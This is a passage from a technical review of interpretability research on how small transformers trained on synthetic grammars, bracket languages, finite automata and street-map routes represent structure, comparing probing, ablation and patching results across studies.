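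$$\ln(vf)+(1-f)\ln 2 \approx 1.21.$$

Both formulas assume vf is large. Here it is only 2, but when Parley sampled grammars of this size, the higher value was still a good approximation. For the next plateau, Parley ran inside–outside with the true rules for the bottom two levels and the average over all possible rules for the levels above. The last plateau is the loss of the full algorithm.

Linear probes were used to test for three hidden symbols at a checkpoint from each stage. Each probe took as input the vector at the last token of the symbol's span.

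| Stage | Training step | What a model needs to reach the predicted loss | Newly readable symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | The last two visible tokens | – |
| 1b | 16,384 | The same two tokens, and the fact that the final span is a triple | Parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | The bottom two levels of rules | Parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | All three levels of rules | Symbol covering tokens 1–9 |

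The order makes sense because, if tokens 22–24 form a valid triple, the last three tokens almost certainly form another. Recognising the parent of tokens 22–24 is therefore enough to get from stage 1a to stage 1b. The early checkpoints also act as a baseline for the probes. If the probe could compute the symbol covering tokens 1–9 by itself, it should have succeeded at every stage, but it succeeded only at the end.

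### How the work is spread over layers

In the fully trained 6-layer and 12-layer models, the symbol covering tokens 1–9 became readable around the middle layer. Parley then trained probes to predict the last token from the final position after each layer. Early in training, only the first few layers improved this prediction. By the end of training, the prediction kept improving throughout the second half of the network, which Parley interprets as an outside pass following an inside pass.

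The evidence for the outside pass is weaker. The last token is always at the right-hand edge of the tree, so only the outside probabilities of spans ending there matter. Parley's probes measured how good the prediction was, not these probabilities, and a network that combined the stored symbols gradually in some other way could produce a similar curve.

Three layers were enough for models trained only on 27-token sentences, which never have to work out the shape of the tree. In these models, the loss of each stage could be achieved after the corresponding layer. When the trees varied, three-layer models never reached the final plateau, even with wider layers and about 10 million training steps. Parley conjectures that this case requires at least four layers.

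Zhou, Wang and Yang report a similar division between layers in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026). They trained ordinary next-token transformers on PCFGs and used probes to show that early layers gather local patterns and later layers combine them into a compact summary of the context. They also constructed a transformer that parses binary PCFGs and whose depth grows only logarithmically with sequence length. This is plausible for balanced trees, because a tree with 1,024 tokens has only ten levels and a network can merge all the spans at one level at once. Zhao and colleagues' construction would need about 2,000 layers for a string of that length.

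Zhou and colleagues report that the trained models closely resemble this construction in both their predictions and internal representations. This is a stronger claim than reporting a good probe score, because the construction specifies what each layer should contain. However, Parley points out that their experiments used a single tree shape, as did those in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues, 2025). A model that always sees the same shape can learn from position alone which tokens belong together, so it avoids much of the difficulty of parsing.

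Lopsided trees are harder to handle in few layers. The tree of a mirror string has about half as many levels as the string has tokens, so merging one level at a time is slow. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, prove that a transformer can still decide whether a string belongs to any given context-free language if it repeats a block of layers a logarithmic number of times. Their method also uses blank tokens as working space, and the number of blanks grows as N⁶ for a string of length N. For unambiguous languages, N³ blanks are enough, with somewhat more repetition. At 100 tokens, that is about a million blanks instead of a trillion. Jerad and colleagues connect this gap with earlier evidence that trained transformers have trouble parsing ambiguous grammars, but their proof leaves open whether another method could use fewer blanks.

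### Stages or parallel learning

Some models learn the parts of a grammar together rather than in stages. Schulz and colleagues split the loss into one term per subgrammar and tracked the terms during training. In small transformers, the terms fell together, even for a grammar with nested subgrammars. They prove that this must happen if a training step that improves one subgrammar never makes another worse. They believe their models meet this condition but have not tested it.

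Schulz and colleagues' models predicted every token, while Parley's predicted only the last one. A loss averaged over all positions mixes tokens that need very different amounts of context, which could blur separate stages into one smooth decline. Schulz and colleagues also used grammars that allowed recursion and had no ambiguous strings. They leave open how to reconcile their result with earlier work that found stages.

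By contrast, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that transformers trained on another synthetic grammar learned the most abstract, global statistics first and more local dependencies later. In Parley's grammars, the random rules make the last token correlate most strongly with nearby tokens, so a learner needs less data to detect those correlations. The local-to-global order over training may therefore reflect the choice of grammar more than a general property of transformers.

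The order of the training data can also affect how a model represents a grammar. Schulz and colleagues trained 30 two-layer models on a Python-like grammar from the start, and 30 more first on one of its subgrammars and then on the full grammar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of attention layers between separately trained models was 0.249 without the subgrammar training and 0.303 with it. The MLP layers were slightly less alike with the subgrammar training.

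### From plateaus to interventions

A plateau can show that a model uses information, unlike a probe. No model that uses only the last two visible tokens can do better than the best two-token predictor, so once the test loss drops below that predictor's loss, the model must be using earlier tokens. Parley derived the plateaus from the grammar, so the explanation is less likely to have been fitted to the curve afterwards.

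The loss still can't tell us which computation the model performs, and the model may use information from somewhere other than the probed vectors. Parley didn't change any activations to test this. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) changes them for bracket strings, and a similar test would be easy to set up here. A researcher could take two 27-token sentences with different symbols over tokens 1–9 and copy the middle-layer vector at position 9 from one to the other. If the fully trained model uses that vector as Parley's account implies, its prediction should move towards what inside–outside gives for the new symbol. At the stage 2 checkpoint, the same swap should have almost no effect.

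## Balanced brackets: what is decodable and what is used

In a string of balanced brackets, a single earlier token determines which closing bracket may come next. A researcher testing whether a model uses this structure therefore knows which information to remove.

### Dyck languages and stacks

A Dyck language contains the balanced strings over $k$ types of bracket. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, give its grammar as

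$$X \to \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad X \to (_i\; X\; )_i\; X \qquad (i = 1,\dots,k),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the empty string. With round and square brackets, "([])" and "()[]" belong to the language and "([)]" does not. The depth at a position is the number of brackets still open there, and Dyck-$(k, D)$ contains only the strings whose depth never exceeds $D$. The limit is less artificial than it looks, since clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely nest more than three deep in natural language.

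The standard way to process such a string uses a stack, a list that changes only at its top. An opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and a closing bracket removes the top item, which must be of the same type. For "([][])":

| Token | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards | ( | ( [ | ( | ( [ | ( | empty |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Closing bracket allowed next | ) | ] | ) | ] | ) | none |

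A new opening bracket is also allowed if the depth is below $D$, and the string may end when the depth is zero. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that a model which always predicts the allowed tokens correctly can also decide whether a string is in the language, because a string belongs exactly when each of its tokens is allowed at its position.

Transformers have no stack, but Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer one that can still match brackets. Its first layer attends equally to all the tokens so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, which gives the depth divided by the position. The second layer uses this to attend to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([][]", the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the first token. Attention that concentrates on this bracket, which would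 be at the top of a stack, is called stack-like.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found stack-like attention in trained models with two layers and four heads. When each string began with a start symbol, at least one head always gave its highest weight to the correct bracket at the lengths seen in training. Without the start symbol, models trained on two bracket types almost never passed this test, even on strings of 40 to 50 tokens. Their predictions on those strings were still nearly perfect, so good predictions evidently don't require stack-like attention.

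### The balance condition

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, worked out what a perfect model does require. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each token a vector that depends only on its bracket type and depth. Let $o$ be the vector of an opening bracket and $c$ the vector of its closing partner. Let $q$ and $q'$ be the vectors of any two closing brackets that leave something open. When the model predicts the token after $q$, the second layer gives a token with vector $x$ the attention score $x^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, q$. The balance condition is

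$$(o - c)^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\,(q - q') = 0.$$

The difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner is the same at every position the model predicts from. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the ratio between the two weights is also fixed. For example, if the opening bracket always gets three times the weight of its partner, and the closing bracket's vector is three times as long and points in the opposite direction, their contributions cancel at every position.

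The argument for the condition resembles the pumping lemma, a standard proof technique that repeats part of a string. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket with another bracket still open, and insert $\beta$ matched pairs. These pairs don't affect which closing bracket may come next. If $v$ is the original attention output and each pair adds $u$, then layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a fixed length, produces

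$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u\rVert}.$$

Unless $u$ is zero, this approaches $u/\lVert u\rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, whatever $v$ was. But the model stores the type of the open bracket in $v$. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) for a round bracket and (0, 1) for a square one, and each pair adds (0.1, 0.1). With no extra pairs, the two normalised vectors are 1.41 apart. With 1,000 pairs, they are 0.01 apart, and with enough pairs no fixed network could distinguish them. A model that predicts perfectly at every length must therefore have $u = 0$, and the balance condition follows if every token contributes something to the output. Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly perfect model trained on strings of length $N$ has an imbalance of at most order $1/N$.

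The condition is also sufficient, because suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough MLP can turn any balanced attention into a perfect model. This includes uniform attention, since setting $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to zero satisfies the equation. After "([]", the square brackets' vectors cancel and leave the vector for a round bracket at depth 1. In longer strings, the vectors for all open brackets remain, each with a direction for its type and depth, and the MLP picks out the one at the current depth. The combined vector contains the entire stack, but the attention weights contain no information about it. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to uniform exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

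### Trained models without a visible stack

To find out which solutions ordinary training favours, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 tokens from Dyck-(2, 4). All the models predicted at least 97 percent of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the random seed, the learning rate and the positional encoding.

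Wen and colleagues measured this variation by summing the squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same string. Across 40 seeds, the average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer, so that its vectors contained only type and depth, reduced the variation to 0.24.

The models with a fixed first layer are not a fair test of whether training favours a stack, because their second layer has no access to positions. It cannot distinguish the most recent bracket from an earlier one of the same type and depth, and it cannot favour the later of two brackets of different types, so no such model could have stack-like attention on every string. The models with an ordinary first layer are better evidence, but Wen and colleagues judged their resemblance to a stack from heat maps, and the variation score compares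 models with each other rather than with a stack.

An attention pattern can also suggest a structure that the model doesn't need. Wen and colleagues trained some models to copy their input. One of them attended to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying, because each token can pass straight through the residual stream.

Most of the models trained to predict brackets did poorly on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Among those with a fixed first layer, models with less balanced attention were less accurate at this length. Wen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalised a model if its predictions for a string changed when a block of matched brackets was placed in front of it. This penalty made attention more balanced and improved accuracy on long strings.

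This supports the theory, but it doesn't isolate attention as the cause. The penalty applies to the model's outputs, so it directly trains the model to ignore completed brackets, whether through attention or another mechanism. Balance was also a less reliable predictor of accuracy on long strings than this experiment suggests. When Wen and colleagues trained on incomplete strings, the correlation disappeared, although the penalty still helped.

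### Removing one attention link

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* intervenes on attention as well as observing it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(20, 10) and on harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and a depth of 18. They mainly measured long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The main models scored between 98.2 and 100 percent.

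Researchers looked for three hidden variables: the depth, the distance between tokens in the tree, and the top of the stack. A linear probe identified the type of the bracket at the top of the stack every time. The second layer gave the correct bracket about 98 percent of its attention or more, compared with a little over 1 percent under uniform attention.

Depth and distance were less clearly decodable. On familiar kinds of string, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. On longer or deeper strings, these fell to between 0.18 and 0.38. The probe's errors for distance were larger than those from always guessing the average, so distance may not be decodable at all. Depth was easier to decode in the models trained on harder languages, where the probe explained 71 to 89 percent of the variance.

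Sharma and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. Removing depth from the models trained on harder languages had no effect on accuracy. For distance, they also removed random directions as a control:

| Directions removed (of 64) | Loss of accuracy, distance probe | Loss of accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
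| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |

The probe's directions mattered less than random ones, probably because random directions overlap more with the directions that carry the bracket type. With 16 directions, the loss was no longer small, but it varied greatly between runs.

Next, they masked the single attention link from the current position to the top of the stack. Long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967, while masking a random link lowered it by only 0.014. This is a weak control, because a random link carries almost no attention. Even so, the drop shows that the models depend on the link to the top of the stack. Allen-Zhu and Li could not establish this kind of dependence for the attention patterns in their cfg3 models.

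Activation patching indicated that the second layer's attention retrieves the opening bracket's type. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong partner. They then copied vectors from the original run into the altered run at the position where the model makes this prediction. Copying a vector from before the second layer's attention recovered almost none of the correct predictions, and copying one from after it recovered all of them. The full recovery was guaranteed, because after the last attention layer a position's output depends only on its own vector. The earlier failure is the informative result, since it means that the first layer had not already moved the bracket's type to that position.

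The same architecture gave similar results on a small test of subject–verb agreement. Each sentence followed a template like "the key to the cabinets", with up to three distracting nouns, and ended with a marker where the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Accuracy was at least 99.2 percent. In three of four training runs, masking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, roughly to chance. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers masked the link in both layers. The sentences are in English, but the template makes the task almost as artificial as the bracket task.

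### Is depth really unused?

The paper concludes that the models encode depth and distance without needing them, but one of its own experiments suggests that the models do make some use of them. Sharma and colleagues translated the probes' directions into the second layer's queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores, and removed them. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.890 when they removed 32. Keeping only those dimensions was also harmful. They infer that the directions help to set the attention but are not enough on their own.

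The two results may differ because of where the ablations took place. The probes read the output of the final block. If the researchers also removed the directions there, the second layer had already found its bracket and the model no longer needed the depth. Depth also matters only before that point in Yao and colleagues' construction.

The first kind of ablation is also weak evidence in general, because it would make even the top of the stack, the one variable the models certainly use, look fairly unimportant. Removing the probe's direction for that variable had a much smaller effect than masking the link. The query and key experiment is also limited, because the paper doesn't compare the result with removing random dimensions, and random removals were very damaging elsewhere.

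*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) provides more evidence that depth guides attention. It also uses two-layer, one-head models trained on Dyck-(20, 10) and finds stack-like attention. In the second layer, the directions of the queries and keys reflected depth, and their lengths reflected position. When a model made a mistake on deeply nested strings, it often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. We would expect such mistakes from a model that looks up brackets by depth and sometimes gets the depth wrong.

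Friedman and colleagues also reduced the model's queries and keys to four dimensions. The reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but often disagreed with it on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. A simple account based on depth may therefore describe the model's behavior well on the training distribution and still miss details that the model relies on elsewhere.

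### Why only some models look like a stack

Wen et al. mostly found no stack, while Friedman et al. and Sharma et al. found a clear one. All three groups' main models had two layers and one head, so the number of layers or heads can't explain the difference.

| | Wen and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 2 or 3 | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| Maximum depth | 4 or 8 | 10 | 10 to 18 |
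| Longest training strings | under 28 | up to 512 | up to 512 |
| Vector width | mostly 50 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| Position encoding | none or linear | learned | learned |

The researchers tested a few possible causes directly. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a start symbol can produce stack-like attention, but Wen and colleagues also used one, so the lack of a start symbol can't explain Wen and colleagues' results. Wen and colleagues tested position encoding only partly. They found mostly non-stack-like patterns both with a linear encoding and with none, but did not report trying the learned encodings that the other two groups used. Random seeds make a difference in both settings. In one of Sharma and colleagues' extra runs, the first layer did the specialised work and the model reached similar accuracy, which is another case of different circuits performing the same task.

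The number of bracket types is a plausible cause that none of these studies tested. The cancelling method, as Wen and colleagues construct it, needs a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Dyck-(2, 4) has 8 combinations, which fit into 50 dimensions. Dyck-(20, 10) has 200, too many for 64 dimensions or 16. Stack-like attention needs far fewer dimensions because it retrieves one bracket at a time. Wen and colleagues also tried three types with a depth of 8, and attention still varied widely, but those 24 combinations fit into 50 dimensions too. The number of dimensions isn't a strict limit, because a network can represent extra directions with some interference between them.

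Longer training strings could have a similar effect. Small imbalances between matched brackets do little harm over 28 tokens but add up over 500, so training on long strings would penalise a model in which matched brackets don't cancel exactly. This too is conjecture, though it fits the poor performance of Wen and colleagues' models on long strings.

Part of the disagreement may also come from what each group measured. Sharma and colleagues measured attention only at closing brackets, where the model has to look back. Wen and colleagues' variation score covers every position, including opening brackets. At an opening bracket, the top of the stack is the current token, so the model can predict its partner without attending to other tokens. Half of the tokens in their main test string are opening brackets. Two models could therefore have similar attention patterns wherever attention matters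 and still get a high variation score. Masking attention to the top of the stack in Wen and colleagues' models would show how many of them depend on it.

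## Finite automata and street maps: models that fit the language without its rules

If bracket strings have a maximum depth, the stack can hold only a limited number of different contents. In Dyck-(2, 4), there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible stacks, so a machine that remembers which of them it is in can process any string of the language. A machine like this is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the next token:

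$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. It starts in even, a 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 10110, it passes through odd, odd, even, odd and odd. Recovering an automaton's rules means finding its states and transitions, though the states may have different names.

### Many steps in few layers

An automaton takes T steps to read a string of T tokens, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can still compute every state correctly with far fewer than T layers.

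One layer is enough for parity. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the tokens so far computes the share of ones. On 10110, the shares are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. Together with the positions, these shares give the counts 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The MLP then only has to classify each count as odd or even.

Other automata need a more general method, which treats each token as a function from states to states. In parity, 1 is the function "switch" and 0 is "keep". The network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs. For 1011, the first pair gives "switch", the second gives "keep", and the two together give "switch", so the string takes the automaton from even to odd. Each round halves the number of functions, so 100 tokens need seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, for strings of length T, a depth proportional to log T is enough for every finite automaton.

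For many automata, the depth doesn't have to grow with T. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) shows that any automaton in a large class called "solvable" can be built from counters that wrap around, as in parity, and memory cells that a token can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either part. An automaton with only five states can fall outside this class if its tokens can rearrange the states in every possible order. No transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can simulate such automata unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

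All these shallow solutions give the right state for every string of length T without computing the states one at a time. Liu and colleagues call them shortcuts, but "parallel algorithms" is a better name, because a shortcut in the earlier sense can fail outside the training distribution.

### Rare counts and longer strings

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata to see what solutions they would learn. The automata included parity, a walk along a line with a wall at each end, and rearrangements of five objects. Each training string had 100 tokens, with the correct state given after each one. For every automaton, the best of up to 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new strings. More complex automata needed more layers, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling partway through. In the walk, some attention heads picked out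 the most recent visit to a wall, as in a solution Liu and colleagues had built by hand.

The parity models were less reliable on unusual strings. In training, half of the tokens were ones on average, and accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from half. We would expect this from a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd. Only about one random string in 62,000 has more than 70 ones among its 100 tokens, so the MLP is trained on almost no such counts. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored state one token at a time, made no mistakes on the same tests.

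Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the positions during training only partly helped. Liu and colleagues got perfect accuracy on longer strings by training a transformer to write out each state in turn, with its attention biased towards recent tokens. That model follows the automaton step by step, so it lacks the speed of the parallel algorithm.

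Counting computes parity exactly, but these networks had learned it only for the counts that were common in training. A parallel algorithm can therefore become a shortcut when a network learns it incompletely, and testing accuracy on ordinary strings will not show whether this has happened.

### Do two histories lead to the same state?

Liu and colleagues' training data included the states. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained only on tokens and judged them by their outputs alone. They define a model as recovering an automaton if, after every valid history, it allows exactly the continuations that the automaton allows.

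A model meets this definition if it always allows exactly the right next tokens, but it can be right nearly always and still fall far short. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks columns at random without tracking the board proposes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

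Their stricter tests come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the smallest automaton for a language, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. For parity, 10 and 01 lead to the same state, while 1 and 11 do not.

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first history and checks whether the model gives every token in them a probability above 1 percent after the second. If any token falls short, the pair scores zero. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are valid after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after only that history. Precision is the share of the continuations the model distinguishes in this way that are in fact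 valid after only that history.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, then its turns as compass directions. Vafa and colleagues created three training sets, one each from shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on each set.

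| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

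The first model found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of places, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's location. But the model rarely treated two routes to the same intersection alike. The last two columns show the results when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's turns with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced a tenth of the turns, the models trained on shortest paths almost never completed a valid ride. The random-walk model did much better, probably because its training data included many indirect routes.

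The compression test is strict because each pair gets 30 chances to fail. If disagreements were spread evenly, a model that disagreed on only one continuation in 43 would score about 0.50. However, Vafa and colleagues report that changing the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in particular pairs.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's rides. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. It added a false street only when the model made an impossible turn, choosing the street that let it follow the remaining ride the furthest. From 6,400 rides, it produced a map with some streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct rides at the model's error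 rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

The training data also mattered in the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the models' own moves, the model trained on random games still completed 97 percent of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5 percent.

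Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seating plans still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. These models had learned from ordinary text, so the result concerns how they use a prompt and is little evidence of whether models recover rules from training data.

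### A good map, badly read

A model could produce an incoherent map because it has no internal map, or because it has a good one but loses track of its position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the residual-stream vectors from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections.

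The model also used these directions. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the direction for the current intersection with the direction for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that would finish the ride from that other intersection. With directions for random intersections, it did so in 8 percent.

To find the streets, the researchers added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. This identified the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets. The method comes close to reading the transition function out of the network, which would mean recovering the rules. But the researchers needed the true intersections to find the directions, so the method could not have mapped an unknown city.

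Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's mistakes to crowding. The model stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of the residual stream, with 90 percent of their variance in 244 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the model can confuse it with another intersection and predict an illegal turn. The signal was weakest late in long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that made up 0.1 percent of ordinary cases and 5.4 percent of those in the map test. Many mix-ups did not lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions.

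These results also cast doubt on what the compression test measures. In 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes. Moving the destination farther away, while keeping the routes up to that intersection the same, lowered compression from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is, as well as on whether the model encodes that the two routes meet.

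Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. That supports the explanation but leaves almost a third of the compression test unexplained. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion also still holds under their definition, which concerns only the continuations a model allows. The good internal map was specific to training on random walks. In the model trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections.

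A different training objective may help a model track its location. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer so that a small network could predict its next hidden vector from the current one and the next token. This encourages the hidden vectors to behave like the states of an automaton. On the same random walks, the compression score was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training, and the share of rides that stayed valid despite frequent random detours rose from 85 to 95 percent. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95 percent, but with a compression score of 0.64, so better handling of detours doesn't require better compression.

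### Keeping one rule when another is broken

Detours keep the taxi on legal streets, but a harsher test gives a model a prompt that already breaks the rules. The training data don't determine the right behaviour for such a prompt, as with $a^n b^n$. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) used six languages, each defined by two rules. They gave models prompts that broke one rule and measured how often the completed string obeyed the other. They compared transformers with LSTMs and with Mamba, which carries a compressed state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens.

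| Language | Rule that can still hold | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Transformer, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| $a^n b^n$ | Equal numbers | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
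| Nested brackets | Square brackets match | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | Equal numbers | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Paired brackets, nesting not required | Square brackets match | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The transformer was best on three languages and nearly equal to the LSTM on the last. It did badly on the first two, which both depend on parity and which a finite automaton can recognise. The final column shows that it broke the parity rule even on ordinary prompts, so it had not learned a rule it could extend. The difference in test loss was small. On the second language, the loss was 0.039 for the transformer and 0.037 for the LSTM, although the LSTM obeyed the rule every time.

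Liu and colleagues trained transformers that did learn parity, but they gave the models the state after every token and counted the best of many runs. Mészáros and colleagues gave their models only the strings and averaged five runs. Results differed widely between those five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.46 for the transformer on the first language.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a model completes an impossible prompt according to the simplest explanation of its training data. Their evidence is that a transformer trained on $a^n b^n$ first learned to put a's before b's, and only later to produce equal numbers of each. Their formal version weights every possible explanation by the length of the shortest program for it, a length that no computer can calculate in general.

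### A hierarchical rule or a linear one

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made it possible to calculate the same idea by comparing a few specific grammars. They trained transformers on artificial English sentences that fitted two rules. In one task, the model had to turn "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" It could learn to move the main verb's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule) or the first auxiliary (a linear rule). The rules differ on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't". The training questions never included such a case.

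The training objective strongly affected which rule the models followed. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, and only language modelling, which predicts every token of both sentences, consistently favoured the hierarchical rule across five tasks. On English questions, models trained this way averaged about 75 percent accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules, and some runs reached 100 percent. Models trained only to produce the question usually did much worse. Having to predict the whole text may make a model more likely to learn to represent phrases.

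Both rules could also exist within one network. At a checkpoint where the full model followed the hierarchical rule 30 percent of the time, Ahuja and colleagues removed some of the attention heads. Removing one set left a network that followed the hierarchical rule 100 percent of the time, and removing a different set left one that always followed the linear rule. They chose the heads using 100 of the sentences on which the two rules differ, so the selection itself could have created the result, but the same procedure failed on untrained networks. They could find the linear part for most of training, but not when they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule.

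To explain the preference, they calculated how probable each grammar is given the training data D:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\,p(G).$$

The prior $p(G)$ penalises grammars with many symbols and rules, and the likelihood $p(D \mid G)$ rewards a close fit to the data. They did this for a simpler task, in which a verb agrees either with its subject or with the nearest noun. The data contained 120 sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb".

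| Grammar | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Regular, linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| List of all sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any word type after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The context-free grammar fits slightly worse than the regular one but is much simpler, so it has the highest combined score for fit and simplicity. Transformers trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With only 12 sentence types, the grammar that allows any order scored highest, and the transformers showed no preference between the two rules.

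Two data sets give limited support for a general account, and the calculation depends on counting each sentence type once. The transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, more than 400 per type. If each type counted 11 times, the regular grammar's better fit would outweigh its complexity, and if each counted 400 times, the plain list would score best. Counting types follows earlier work on how children might learn syntax, but it is unclear why gradient descent would weigh the data that way.

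### Extracting the automaton

Ahuja and colleagues started from grammars they already had. The L* algorithm can build an automaton without a grammar. It constructs a candidate automaton from answers about whether particular strings are acceptable, then revises it using strings on which it is wrong. For parity, the empty string and 1 get different answers, so the automaton needs two states. The string 11 behaves like the empty string, so a second 1 leads back to the first state.

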